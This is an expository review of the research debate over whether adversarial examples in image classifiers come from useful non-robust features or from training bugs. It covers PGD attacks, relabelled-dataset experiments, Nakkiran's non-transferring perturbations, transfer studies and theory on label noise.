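# Evidence that some adversarial examples are bugs rather than features

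## What the dispute is about, and the experiment that started it

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network misclassifies after a change too slight to alter the input's true class. In the best-known case, adding a faint noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence, although a person cannot tell the altered photograph from the original. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2013. They are a security problem because an attacker can produce them on purpose, and a theoretical puzzle because the networks that misclassify them classify ordinary, unseen images very well.

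Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as defects, caused by the large number of dimensions in an image or by accidents of a finite training set. In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work because they change patterns that really do predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. Their main evidence was an experiment in which they trained a network on images that all appear to carry the wrong label, and it learned to classify ordinary images correctly. According to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing view is still that such patterns are brittle shortcuts that help networks reach correct answers. The dispute is about whether this account covers all adversarial examples or only some of them.

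### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here scaled between 0 and 1. Much of the work in this field uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so it has 3,072 numbers. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers, and the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the maximum size of δ.

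Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every number change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the perturbation's total length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget of 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, allows an attacker to change every number in the image by about 2.3 brightness steps, or a single number by half its range.

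The standard way to find a perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is small when the network puts high confidence in the right class. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. In the targeted form of the attack, the attacker picks a class t that the network should report and repeats the step

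xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · ∇L(f, xₖ, t) )

starting from the original image x₀ = x. Here f is the network, L(f, xₖ, t) is its loss on the current image if t were the correct answer, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, meaning the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Subtracting a small multiple α of the gradient moves the image towards class t. The projection Π then pulls the result back to the nearest image within ε of the original, in case the step went too far. An untargeted attack has no t: it climbs the loss for the true class and accepts any error that results.

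In practice, attackers rescale the gradient. For L-infinity attacks they keep only its sign, so every input value changes by the same amount, and for L2 attacks they fix the length of each step. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps of length 0.1. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used 10 steps of length 0.5 within an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used. This difference is relevant when comparing the two sets of results.

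The main defence turns the attack into a training method. In adversarial training, as *Feature Purification* (2020) describes it, one computes adversarial examples from the training images, trains the network on those in place of the originals, and keeps repeating the process. Formally, the weights θ should minimise

E[ max over δ within the budget of L(f_θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the true class and E is the average over the data. The maximum stands for the attacker, who finds the worst perturbation for each image. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained in the standard way classified 95.25% of test images correctly, and none at all under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. An adversarially trained network got 90.83% of unaltered images right and 70.90% under the same attack. The second figure in each pair is the network's robust accuracy. Adversarial training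 bought a great deal of it, then, for about four and a half points of ordinary accuracy.

### Useful features, robust and non-robust

That small loss of accuracy hints that a standard network uses something that an adversarially trained one does not. Ilyas and colleagues proposed definitions to try to describe what that is.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a single number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or it might measure something that nobody has a word for. For simplicity they take the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and rescale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if it correlates with the label:

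E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

E[ inf over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here "inf" means the lowest value that y · f(x + δ) can reach. It is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls the quantity on the left "robust usefulness". A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second condition even when γ = 0. It correlates with the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can make that correlation negative.

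To illustrate the difference, suppose that an "image" consists of two numbers. The first, u, is its overall brightness, which equals the label y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. The second, v, is a faint texture that always equals 0.05 · y. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

The first feature is brightness itself, f₁ = u. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can push u by at most 0.1 against the label, which leaves 0.7, so brightness is a robust feature. The second feature is texture, multiplied by 20 to give it variance one, so f₂ = 20v. It always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. Texture is therefore the better feature on ordinary data, but it is not robust, because a push of 0.1 on v moves f₂ by 2, from 1 down to −1. A classifier that relies on texture alone gets every ordinary image right and every attacked image wrong, while one that relies on brightness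 gets 90% right in both cases.

Standard training rewards features only for being useful, whether or not they are robust, so training on this data encourages a network to rely on the texture. According to Ilyas and colleagues, real networks do the same with real photographs, and attackers exploit this. Nakkiran considers their definition of non-robust features vacuous because every data distribution has such features under it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition does not fully capture the intuitive notion and that their experiments establish something stronger than it can express.

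### Training on labels that look wrong

The experiment, here called the relabelled-dataset test, checks whether perturbations made by PGD contain anything useful for classifying ordinary images.

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images.
2. For each training image x of class y, choose a target class t, and use targeted PGD against that network to make an altered image which it classifies as t.
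3. Store the altered image with the label t. To a person it still looks like class y, so the label appears to be a mistake.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, and on nothing else.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, which differed only in how they chose the target class t. In the random version, they drew t uniformly from all the classes. In the shifted version, t was always the next class on the list, y + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. Every bird in CIFAR-10 was therefore labelled "cat", and every truck, the last class, was labelled "aeroplane". They also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad kinds of animal. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

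| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

After training on the random version, the new network scored 63.3% on the test, far above the 10% that guessing gets on CIFAR-10. The visible content of an image in that version has no relation to its label. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, with no bearing on what birds or trucks look like, the new network should have learned nothing that would help it on the test.

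The shifted version is even harder to explain away, because a network trained on it would be expected to score worse than chance. The visible content of the training images perfectly predicts their labels, since every image that looks like a bird is labeled "cat". A network that learned this rule would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring the new network against shifted test labels. Its predictions matched those labels only 16.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the true ones. Instead of relying on the visible birds, the network had mostly learned to use something in the perturbations that also distinguishes cats in unaltered images.

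They also ran a control in which they made the shifted dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions such small perturbations mostly fail to change. As common sense would suggest, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. So the procedure does not produce good accuracy on the true labels with just any perturbations.

The random version has a known weakness called robust feature leakage. With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the assigned label, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a weak correlation that the new network can learn. In the two-number example, the correlation for brightness goes from 0 to 0.1. With shifted targets, the same feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a perturbation within the budget is too small to reverse this, since brightness only moves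 from −0.8 to −0.7.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. Trained on the random dataset, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because a deep network might find more. He compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the paper's result for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Trained on the shifted dataset with the same features, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concludes that the random result should be treated with caution and that the shifted result stands.

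*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently replicated the finding, and that Nakkiran found the effect easy to produce under many variations. His numbers support the original result less strongly, though. With L2 attacks, his new network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With L-infinity attacks, it scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so in that case the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. Both scores on the true labels are well above chance, which shows that the perturbations carry useful information. How much a network relies on that information rather than on what a person would see appears to depend on the attack and the size of perturbation it allows.

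Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of medical images, with perturbations limited to 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. The new networks scored well above chance on all five, including 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues infer that only non-robust features can account for this. Given Goh's measurement, that inference is too strong for a test with random targets. Running the shifted version on the same images would show how much of the accuracy comes from leakage. Their other results do fit the account. Under attack, the standard networks got almost nothing right, whereas adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74% accuracy. Adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy, by as much as 12 points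 on PathMNIST.

Some theory also supports the effect. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal samples, and concludes that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the class for a new network to generalise. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the orthogonality assumption and proved a similar result for any data distribution if the network is wide enough. Neither proof covers the deep networks used in the experiments.

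### World 1 and World 2

Ilyas and colleagues had two pictures in mind when they designed the test, and the later debate has kept their names for them.

In World 1, adversarial examples are bugs. The network is sensitive to directions that have nothing to do with the classes, because it overfitted a limited sample or because it behaves erratically on inputs that are not natural images. If these were the only causes, a better model that did not have these faults should not be vulnerable. In World 2, adversarial examples are features. The perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat changes patterns that really are more common in photographs of cats. A network that relies on those patterns for its accuracy is vulnerable because of them, so fixing its overfitting will not help.

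Adding a third number, n, to the invented example shows why the two worlds predict different outcomes for the relabelled-dataset test. This number is noise, set to 0.05 or −0.05 by a coin toss. A network trained on a few images in which n happened to match the label might put a large weight on it, and an attacker could then fool the network by changing n alone. A new network trained on the relabelled dataset built from those attacks will learn that n indicates the class, because in the altered images it does. On ordinary images n is still a coin toss, so the new network does no better than chance, as World 1 predicts. If the first network relied on the texture v instead, the attacks change v, the new network learns that v indicates the class, and it classifies every ordinary image correctly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make the same argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*,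 using a single feature that fails to generalise.

World 2 also predicts transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network will fool another that was trained separately, because both have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a shifted dataset made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. That is what one would expect if learning from perturbations and being fooled by them both depend on shared features, although five designs is a small sample.

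An accuracy of 43.7% is incompatible with a pure World 1, but it is much weaker evidence for a pure World 2. The test measures a single accuracy for a whole dataset of altered images, so a new network could score well even if only some of those images contained useful patterns and the rest fooled the first network in some meaningless way. The test also doesn't cover perturbations that PGD would not ordinarily find. Nakkiran built some of these, which fool one network but give others nothing to learn, and concluded that the two worlds are not mutually exclusive and that "we are in both".

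The 2019 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", allowed in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability might have causes other than non-robust features, but many people took the title to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs. On August 6, 2019, in their reply to Nakkiran, Goh and the other commentators, Engstrom and colleagues listed two "non-claims", things they had not meant to assert. The first was "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs". They noted that several earlier papers had already proved that vulnerability can arise from overfitting or from high dimension. Their own thesis was that removing the bugs would not be enough, since useful non-robust features would remain. The second non-claim was that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. They had shown that the data matter, in part by rebuilding the training images so that standard training gave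 a fairly robust network, but a given type of network might still be unable to learn some of the non-robust features in the data.

After that clarification, there was little disagreement about whether both causes are possible. The remaining questions were how many kinds of adversarial example there are and how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) focuses on adversarial examples that the 2019 theory leaves out, which work without adding or removing any feature of the data, and calls them "adversarial bugs".

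## Perturbations that fool one network and teach nothing to others

Nakkiran built perturbations that make one network predict a target class, while other networks trained separately on the same task still predict the true class. He reasoned that whatever separately trained networks have in common probably comes from the data, so a perturbation that works on only one of them should contain little that could be learned from the data. He then ran the relabelled-dataset test on these perturbations to see whether a new network could learn anything from them.

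### How the attack works

Nakkiran guessed that the gradient PGD follows has two components. One carries real features of the target class. For example, if an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane, the gradient will tend to make the photograph bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky. The other component is random, specific to the network, and leads away from natural images. PGD steps along both at once, and Nakkiran wanted to keep only the random component.

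Nobody can read the two components off a single gradient, so he used an ensemble to estimate the shared one. He trained the network to be attacked, f, on CIFAR-10, and then trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, from fresh random starts. All eleven were ResNet18s, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true class. Targeted PGD minimises the first term alone. The second term is small when the ten other networks put high confidence in the true class. Each step of the attack is

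xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · [ ∇L(f, xₖ, t) + averageᵢ ∇L(fᵢ, xₖ, y) ] )

and everything else is as in PGD. Nakkiran took ten steps, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, or with the L2 budget of 2.5 and steps of 0.5.

The invented three-number images show how the two terms interact. In one image of class +1, the texture is v = 0.05 and the noise is n = 0.05. Because of its random initialization, f computes the score 20v + 40n, while the other networks compute 20v. Each network predicts class +1 when its score is positive. PGD lowers both v and n by the full budget of 0.1, which takes the score of f from 3 to −3 and the score of the others from 1 to −1, so the example transfers. The ensemble term opposes lowering v because that raises the loss of the other networks, but it doesn't oppose lowering n, which they don't use. If v stays where it is and n falls by 0.1, f scores −1 and is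 fooled, while the others still score 1.

In practice, the gradients do not cancel exactly. Nakkiran used cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is almost zero while a network is confident and correct. The ensemble term therefore has little effect in the first steps and grows stronger as the ten networks become less confident in the true class.

### Results

| Attack | Fools f | Transfers | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
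|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

To measure transfer, Nakkiran trained a new ResNet18 that was not in the ensemble and counted how often it predicted the same target class as f. The L-infinity figure of 0.8% is about as low as possible, because a classifier that gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, will predict any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. The ten networks in the ensemble were evidently enough to represent an eleventh of the same design.

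The attack lost almost no effectiveness against f itself. For nearly every image, some perturbation within the ordinary budget fools f but not its sibling networks, which is why Nakkiran remarks that "bugs are abundant as well". The result shows that such perturbations are easy to find when deliberately sought, but not how often an ordinary attack produces one.

The last two columns give the results of the relabelled-dataset test with shifted targets, in which every image of a bird is labelled "cat". After training on Nakkiran's L-infinity perturbations, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned to call things that look like birds cats, as a person would expect. The control that Ilyas and colleagues ran with an adversarially trained network gave similar results, at 5.8% and 65.5%.

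### Absent or cancelled

Nakkiran concluded that these adversarial examples are pure bugs. Measurements show that the perturbations fool f within the budget and do not affect other ResNet18s. The conclusion also assumes that the ensemble's shared responses are a good guide to the useful features in the data. This is reasonable but inexact, because the eleven networks were trained on the same images and may also share responses to accidents of that sample. Avoiding those accidents as if they were features would make the attack miss some bugs, but it would not make a feature look like a bug.

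The weakest part of the argument is the step from the relabelled-dataset test to the claim that the perturbations contain no features of the target class. The ensemble term discourages such features, but it also rewards evidence for the source class. If the source is a dog and the target a frog, the perturbation might satisfy both terms by leaving out frog features and exploiting some quirk of f. Or it might add frog features to which f gives unusual weight and also strengthen the faint dog textures on which the ensemble relies. These textures could cancel the effect of the frog features on the ensemble, so that it still classifies the image as a dog.

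The shifted version of the test cannot separate these cases. Every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", so the visible dog predicts the label perfectly, and any added dog texture makes that rule even easier to learn. Even a network trained on unaltered photographs with shifted labels would score well on the shifted labels and badly on the true ones. The 2.5% therefore shows only that frog features, if there were any, had less influence on the network than everything in the image that indicates a dog.

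Random targets remove most of this competition. When the label is drawn at random, a picture of a dog is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog", so evidence for "dog" doesn't help predict the label, whether it was in the photograph or added by the attack. The useful evidence that remains is whatever the perturbation adds for the target class. If it adds target features, a new network can learn them and score above the 10% expected from guessing. The robust feature leakage that Goh measured makes a high score on random targets hard to interpret, but not a low one, since leakage could only have raised the score.

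In January 2026 *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported this version of the test, as part of a replication of Nakkiran's experiment on CIFAR-10. With ordinary PGD, the new networks scored 62.0% after training on random targets and 33.4% on shifted ones, compared with the 63.3% and 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues got. With Nakkiran's loss, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. The replication is the basis for the paper's own methods of sorting individual examples, which use an ensemble and random changes to the image.

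The 11.3% figure is the most informative number in this dispute. If Nakkiran's perturbations had contained ordinary target features hidden under extra evidence for the source class, random labels should have revealed them, but almost nothing turned up. It is hard to tell whether the 1.3 points above chance mean anything. Independent guesses on 10,000 test images would rarely miss 10% by that much, but a network that has learned nothing useful does not guess independently from one image to the next. Nakkiran warns that some leakage of non-robust features may survive the ensemble term and may be hard to remove completely, and suggests that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuous spectrum.

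One form of cancellation could also occur with random targets. When the ensemble begins to mistake an altered dog for a truck, the ensemble term pushes the image towards "dog" and specifically against evidence for "truck". The attack might then raise the truck features that f uses and lower different truck features that the ensemble uses. A new network trained on such images would learn to treat the raised features as evidence for "truck" and the lowered ones as evidence against it. Real trucks have both, so the two would work against each other on ordinary photographs, and the network's accuracy could end up near chance.

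A better test would leave the shared features unchanged instead of pushing them back. Nakkiran mentions a variant of his attack that nearly does this by subtracting the ensemble's average gradient towards the target class from f's, to remove whatever the gradients have in common. He found that it worked well for small budgets but the main version was easier to optimise for larger ones, and he gives no figures for the variant. Running the relabelled-dataset test on it with random targets would largely settle the question.

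### The reply, and what each side gave up

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that Nakkiran had made adversarial examples based on bugs in a realistic setting. They called his experiments, especially a toy problem with black and white squares, a neat demonstration of what earlier theory had predicted. They thought the results did not affect their main thesis, that removing the bugs would not be enough.

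Engstrom and colleagues also argued that the result strengthens the connection between transfer and useful features. Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transfer, and new networks learn hardly anything from them. An earlier plot compares how much each of five network designs learns from a ResNet-50's perturbations with how often those perturbations fool it. When Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot, its point fell on the existing trend line.

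The extra point supports the connection less than it appears to. The original five points all came from one set of perturbations and differed in the design of the network that learned from them, whereas Nakkiran's point comes from a different set. His loss also lowers both plotted quantities by construction, because added evidence for the source class stops an example from transferring and helps the new network learn the shifted rule. The point would therefore be low on both axes whether target features were absent or cancelled. The random-target replication is better evidence for the connection, because the added source evidence cannot explain the low score there.

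Nakkiran described features as "leaking" into the perturbations made by ordinary PGD, as if they were a by-product. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a small leak would not have been enough to make a new network prefer the perturbations to the visible content, which is what happened in their shifted experiment. Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD support this reply for L2 attacks but count against it for L-infinity attacks.

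The exchange resolved most of the original disagreement. Nakkiran granted that standard PGD finds features, and that whether an adversarial example is a feature or a bug depends on how one searches for it. In the revised version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues cite his construction as a case of adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. They also cite it as evidence that adversarial examples transfer when networks have learned similar brittle features.

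### Attacks aimed at chosen networks

Other researchers had practical reasons for wanting an attack that fools only some networks. *Friend-Safe Adversarial Examples in an Evasion Attack on a Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Yoon and Choi, 2017) considers a battlefield where an altered image should deceive the enemy's classifier but not one's own. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its attack fooled the enemy network every time while the friendly one made no mistakes. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem of making several classifiers give outputs chosen in advance, and argued that the answer depends on how far the classifiers "think alike".

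The most useful follow-up for judging Nakkiran's claim is *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who pointed out that nobody knew whether his approach would work across network designs. Their attack maximises the loss of the networks it is meant to fool minus the loss of the networks it is meant to protect, which is similar to Nakkiran's formula but untargeted. They also tried protecting a network whose weights the attacker did not have, by using similar networks in its place. The table shows how often examples aimed at a ResNet50 also fooled a VGG16, an older and quite different design. The attack on the ResNet50 succeeded at least 95% of the time in every row.

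| Network used to protect the VGG16 | VGG16 fooled, CIFAR-10 | VGG16 fooled, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 74.78% | 50.28% |
| The VGG16 itself | 1.24% | 0.58% |
| A retrained VGG16 | 5.75% | 26.34% |
| A VGG11 and a VGG19 | 20.03% | 32.86% |
| A VGG11 alone | 41.82% | 39.92% |

An attacker can easily avoid fooling a second network if it can inspect that network. This doesn't establish a bug in the relevant sense, because the attack may have found a weak spot in one network and avoided it in the other. Avoiding fooling networks the attacker has never seen is harder, and the table shows that success depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble them. Nakkiran's 0.8% comes from the most favourable case, which used small images and ten stand-ins of the same design as the network he tested. On ImageNet, using a single retrained VGG16 cut the transfer rate by only about half.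 These attacks also used a large budget (ε = 32, evidently on the 0–255 scale), which the group chose because it makes examples transfer more readily.

Wang and colleagues also found that they could predict which networks a perturbation would fool from the perturbation alone. They made perturbations with one network and trained a classifier to predict whether each would fool both of two other networks, only the first, only the second, or neither. With a separate classifier for each image class, the predictions were right about 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a perturbation that fools only one network can have a recognisable pattern. A learner can use that pattern to identify the vulnerable network, even if the pattern has nothing to do with what dogs or trucks look like.

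*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes targeted adversarial examples that transfer from a network to copies derived from it, but not to networks trained independently. They are intended for identifying stolen models, but they are also a reason not to treat all transfer as a sign of useful features. A copy may inherit a quirk of the original, and in an ensemble of copies that shared quirk would look like a feature of the data.

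*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, altering images so that only one chosen network can still classify them. A network's first layer multiplies the image by a matrix W, and there are many directions δ for which Wδ is close to zero. Adding noise along those directions barely changes what the rest of the chosen network receives. Another network has a different W, so the same noise disrupts it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 kept 97.7% accuracy on images altered for it, while four other designs fell to between 9.4% and 13.6%. Networks with the same design as the chosen network but different weights scored between 8.2% and 21.0%.

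These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. If the reported noise level is defined in the usual way, the typical change is about 25 brightness steps per value, three times the maximum under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the altered images are not meant for people to interpret. They show that two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still differ greatly in which input directions have little effect on their outputs. Nakkiran's attack depends on differences of this general kind, on a much smaller scale.

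### When networks make different mistakes

An adversarial example that fails to transfer may still change something useful, because the other classifier may not use that feature. The converse of Nakkiran's result therefore doesn't follow, and failure to transfer doesn't prove that an example is a bug. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had already given examples of settings in which transfer does not occur. In one of them, the researchers added an artificial pattern to handwritten digits, trained a linear and a quadratic classifier, and could then fool either one without fooling the other. They suspected that the two had learned different features.

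In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on neural networks by giving adversarial examples made for one network to a second, and recording whether the second was right, made the same mistake as the first, or made a different one. Most of the errors were the same mistake, as the feature account predicts. But different mistakes occurred even between networks with the same design and initial weights. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, these different mistakes made up around 20% of outcomes for a targeted single-step attack. Larger perturbations increased the number of shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

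They then built an attack that sends two networks to two different wrong classes at once, by minimising

L(F₁, x, t₁) + L(F₂, x, t₂)

Nakkiran's loss has the same form, with an ensemble in place of F₂ and the true class in place of t₂. Waseda and colleagues' attack steered both networks as intended for over 90% of the CIFAR-10 images, within an L2 budget of 1.0. They drew t₁ and t₂ at random for each image and ran the relabelled-dataset test twice on the same altered images, once with t₁ as the label and once with t₂. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where F₁ was always a ResNet-18.

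| F₂ | Label used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | t₁ (ResNet-18's target) | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| VGG-16 | t₂ (VGG-16's target) | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, same initial weights | t₁ | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18, same initial weights | t₂ | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In the first row, the attack steered the VGG-16 to a different class from the ResNet-18, so by the ordinary measure these examples did not transfer between the two. Yet a new VGG-16 trained on them, with the ResNet-18's target as the label, classified 53.9% of ordinary images correctly. That is well above the 23.5% that Goh's linear classifier got from leakage in the original random dataset, although the perturbation budget here is twice as large and may leak more. One perturbation can therefore contain useful features of two classes, with each network responding more strongly to a different set. Nakkiran's shifted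 test could not exclude this kind of cancellation, and it does occur when the attack has to target only two networks.

Nakkiran's perturbations had to leave the predictions of a whole ensemble unchanged, and in the 2026 replication, networks trained on them learned little, even with random labels. The contrast suggests that failure to transfer to one other network is weak evidence of a bug, while failure to transfer to many is much stronger evidence. In another of Waseda and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary targeted attack produced 4,586 examples that fooled a ResNet-18, but a VGG-16 classified 3,910 of them correctly. It would be rash to conclude from this that all 3,910 are bugs.

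In Waseda and colleagues' experiment, a new VGG-16 trained on images labeled with the VGG-16's targets reached 71.0% accuracy, but a new ResNet-18 trained on the same images reached only 10.2%. They treat every figure in their table as better than chance, but 10.2% is effectively chance. The ResNet-18's training run may have failed, since ResNet-18s learned well from most of the other datasets. If it did not, then whether a network can learn from a perturbation depends partly on the network's design. Neither Nakkiran nor the 2026 replication reports results for learners of several designs, so a different kind of network might still learn from the perturbations that theirs learned nothing from.

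## Vulnerable networks trained on data with no brittle features

Nakkiran made his non-transferring perturbations for networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs also contain useful non-robust features. He therefore added a toy problem whose data, he argues, have no brittle direction. A standard network trained on these data is still fragile. This gives "bug" a second meaning, a failure of training that produces a fragile classifier even though the data permit a robust one.

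### Adversarial squares

Each image in the toy problem is all black or all white and the same size as a CIFAR-10 image, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number is −1 for black or +1 for white, plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The label gives the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

A very simple rule, which adds up all the numbers and reports the sign, solves this problem robustly. In a white image every number is at least 0.9, so the sum stays positive if an attacker changes each number by less than 0.9. The same holds for black images with the signs reversed. No rule could do much better, because changes of about 1 can turn black and white images into the same grey. The rule always gets the colour right, so it disagrees with the labels that are wrong.

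Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, so it had memorised nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. Changing each number by 0.01 was then enough to flip the predicted class of almost every test image. The sum rule withstands changes 90 times as large, and the noise already in the images is up to ten times as large. When he stopped training after one epoch (a single pass through the training images), the network was robust.

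He attributes the difference to what the network learns first. Colour predicts 90% of the labels, and the network learns this early. After that, it can reduce its training error only by labelling some white images black. Those images differ from other white images only in their pixel noise, so the network's output has to change sharply over a very short distance. When the function is that steep, small changes can easily push other images across the decision boundary too. Both kinds of noise are necessary. The wrong labels give the network something to memorise, and the pixel noise lets it give white images different labels, which no function could do if they were identical.

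A rough calculation shows why steepness helps the attacker. Suppose the network recognises one mislabelled image by adding up its pixel noise with weights of +a or −a, chosen to match the signs of that noise. The total is about 154a on that image, but only about 3a on any other, where the noise mostly cancels. An attacker who shifts each of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.01 in the direction of its weight adds 31a, because all the changes raise the total. The network has about 500 such images of each colour to memorise, and one perturbation can push towards many of them at once. It can therefore classify ordinary test images well and still fail under changes much smaller than the noise.

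Engstrom and colleagues cited the same squares as evidence that the data matter. Standard networks become vulnerable on this problem only when there is label noise and overfitting, so ResNets or gradient descent alone cannot be the cause. The data do matter, but these adversarial examples are still not features, because memorising the wrong labels in the training set does not help a network classify new images.

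### What wrong labels guarantee

Networks often memorise wrong labels and still do well on test images, which theorists call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that it can be far from benign under attack. They assume that a share c₁ of the data lies in N small balls of radius ρ, that each ball holds at least c₂/N of the data, and that all the points in a ball belong to one class. Each training label is wrong with probability η. Suppose the number of training points, m, satisfies

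m ≥ (N / (η · c₂)) · log(N / δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable to perturbations of size 2ρ on at least a share c₁ of the data. This is because, with that many training points, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and an attacker can move any other input in the ball to that point with a perturbation of at most 2ρ.

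The squares satisfy these assumptions with two balls of radius 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, one for each colour. With 10% label noise, 106 training images are enough to conclude with 99% certainty that any classifier that fits the labels fails on every image under changes of 0.2. A classifier could treat each memorised image as an isolated exception and use the sum rule everywhere else. It would withstand changes of about 0.18, because a new white image in 3,072 dimensions almost never comes closer than that to a memorised one. So wrong labels alone account for the fall from 0.9 to about 0.2, and the further fall to 0.01 must come from the way the ResNet18 fits them.

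These perturbations move an input towards particular mislabelled images, so they should work on any network that memorised the same images. The argument gives no reason to expect them to work on a network trained on a different sample. Mislabelled images are therefore one possible source of the accidents that the networks in Nakkiran's ensemble might share.

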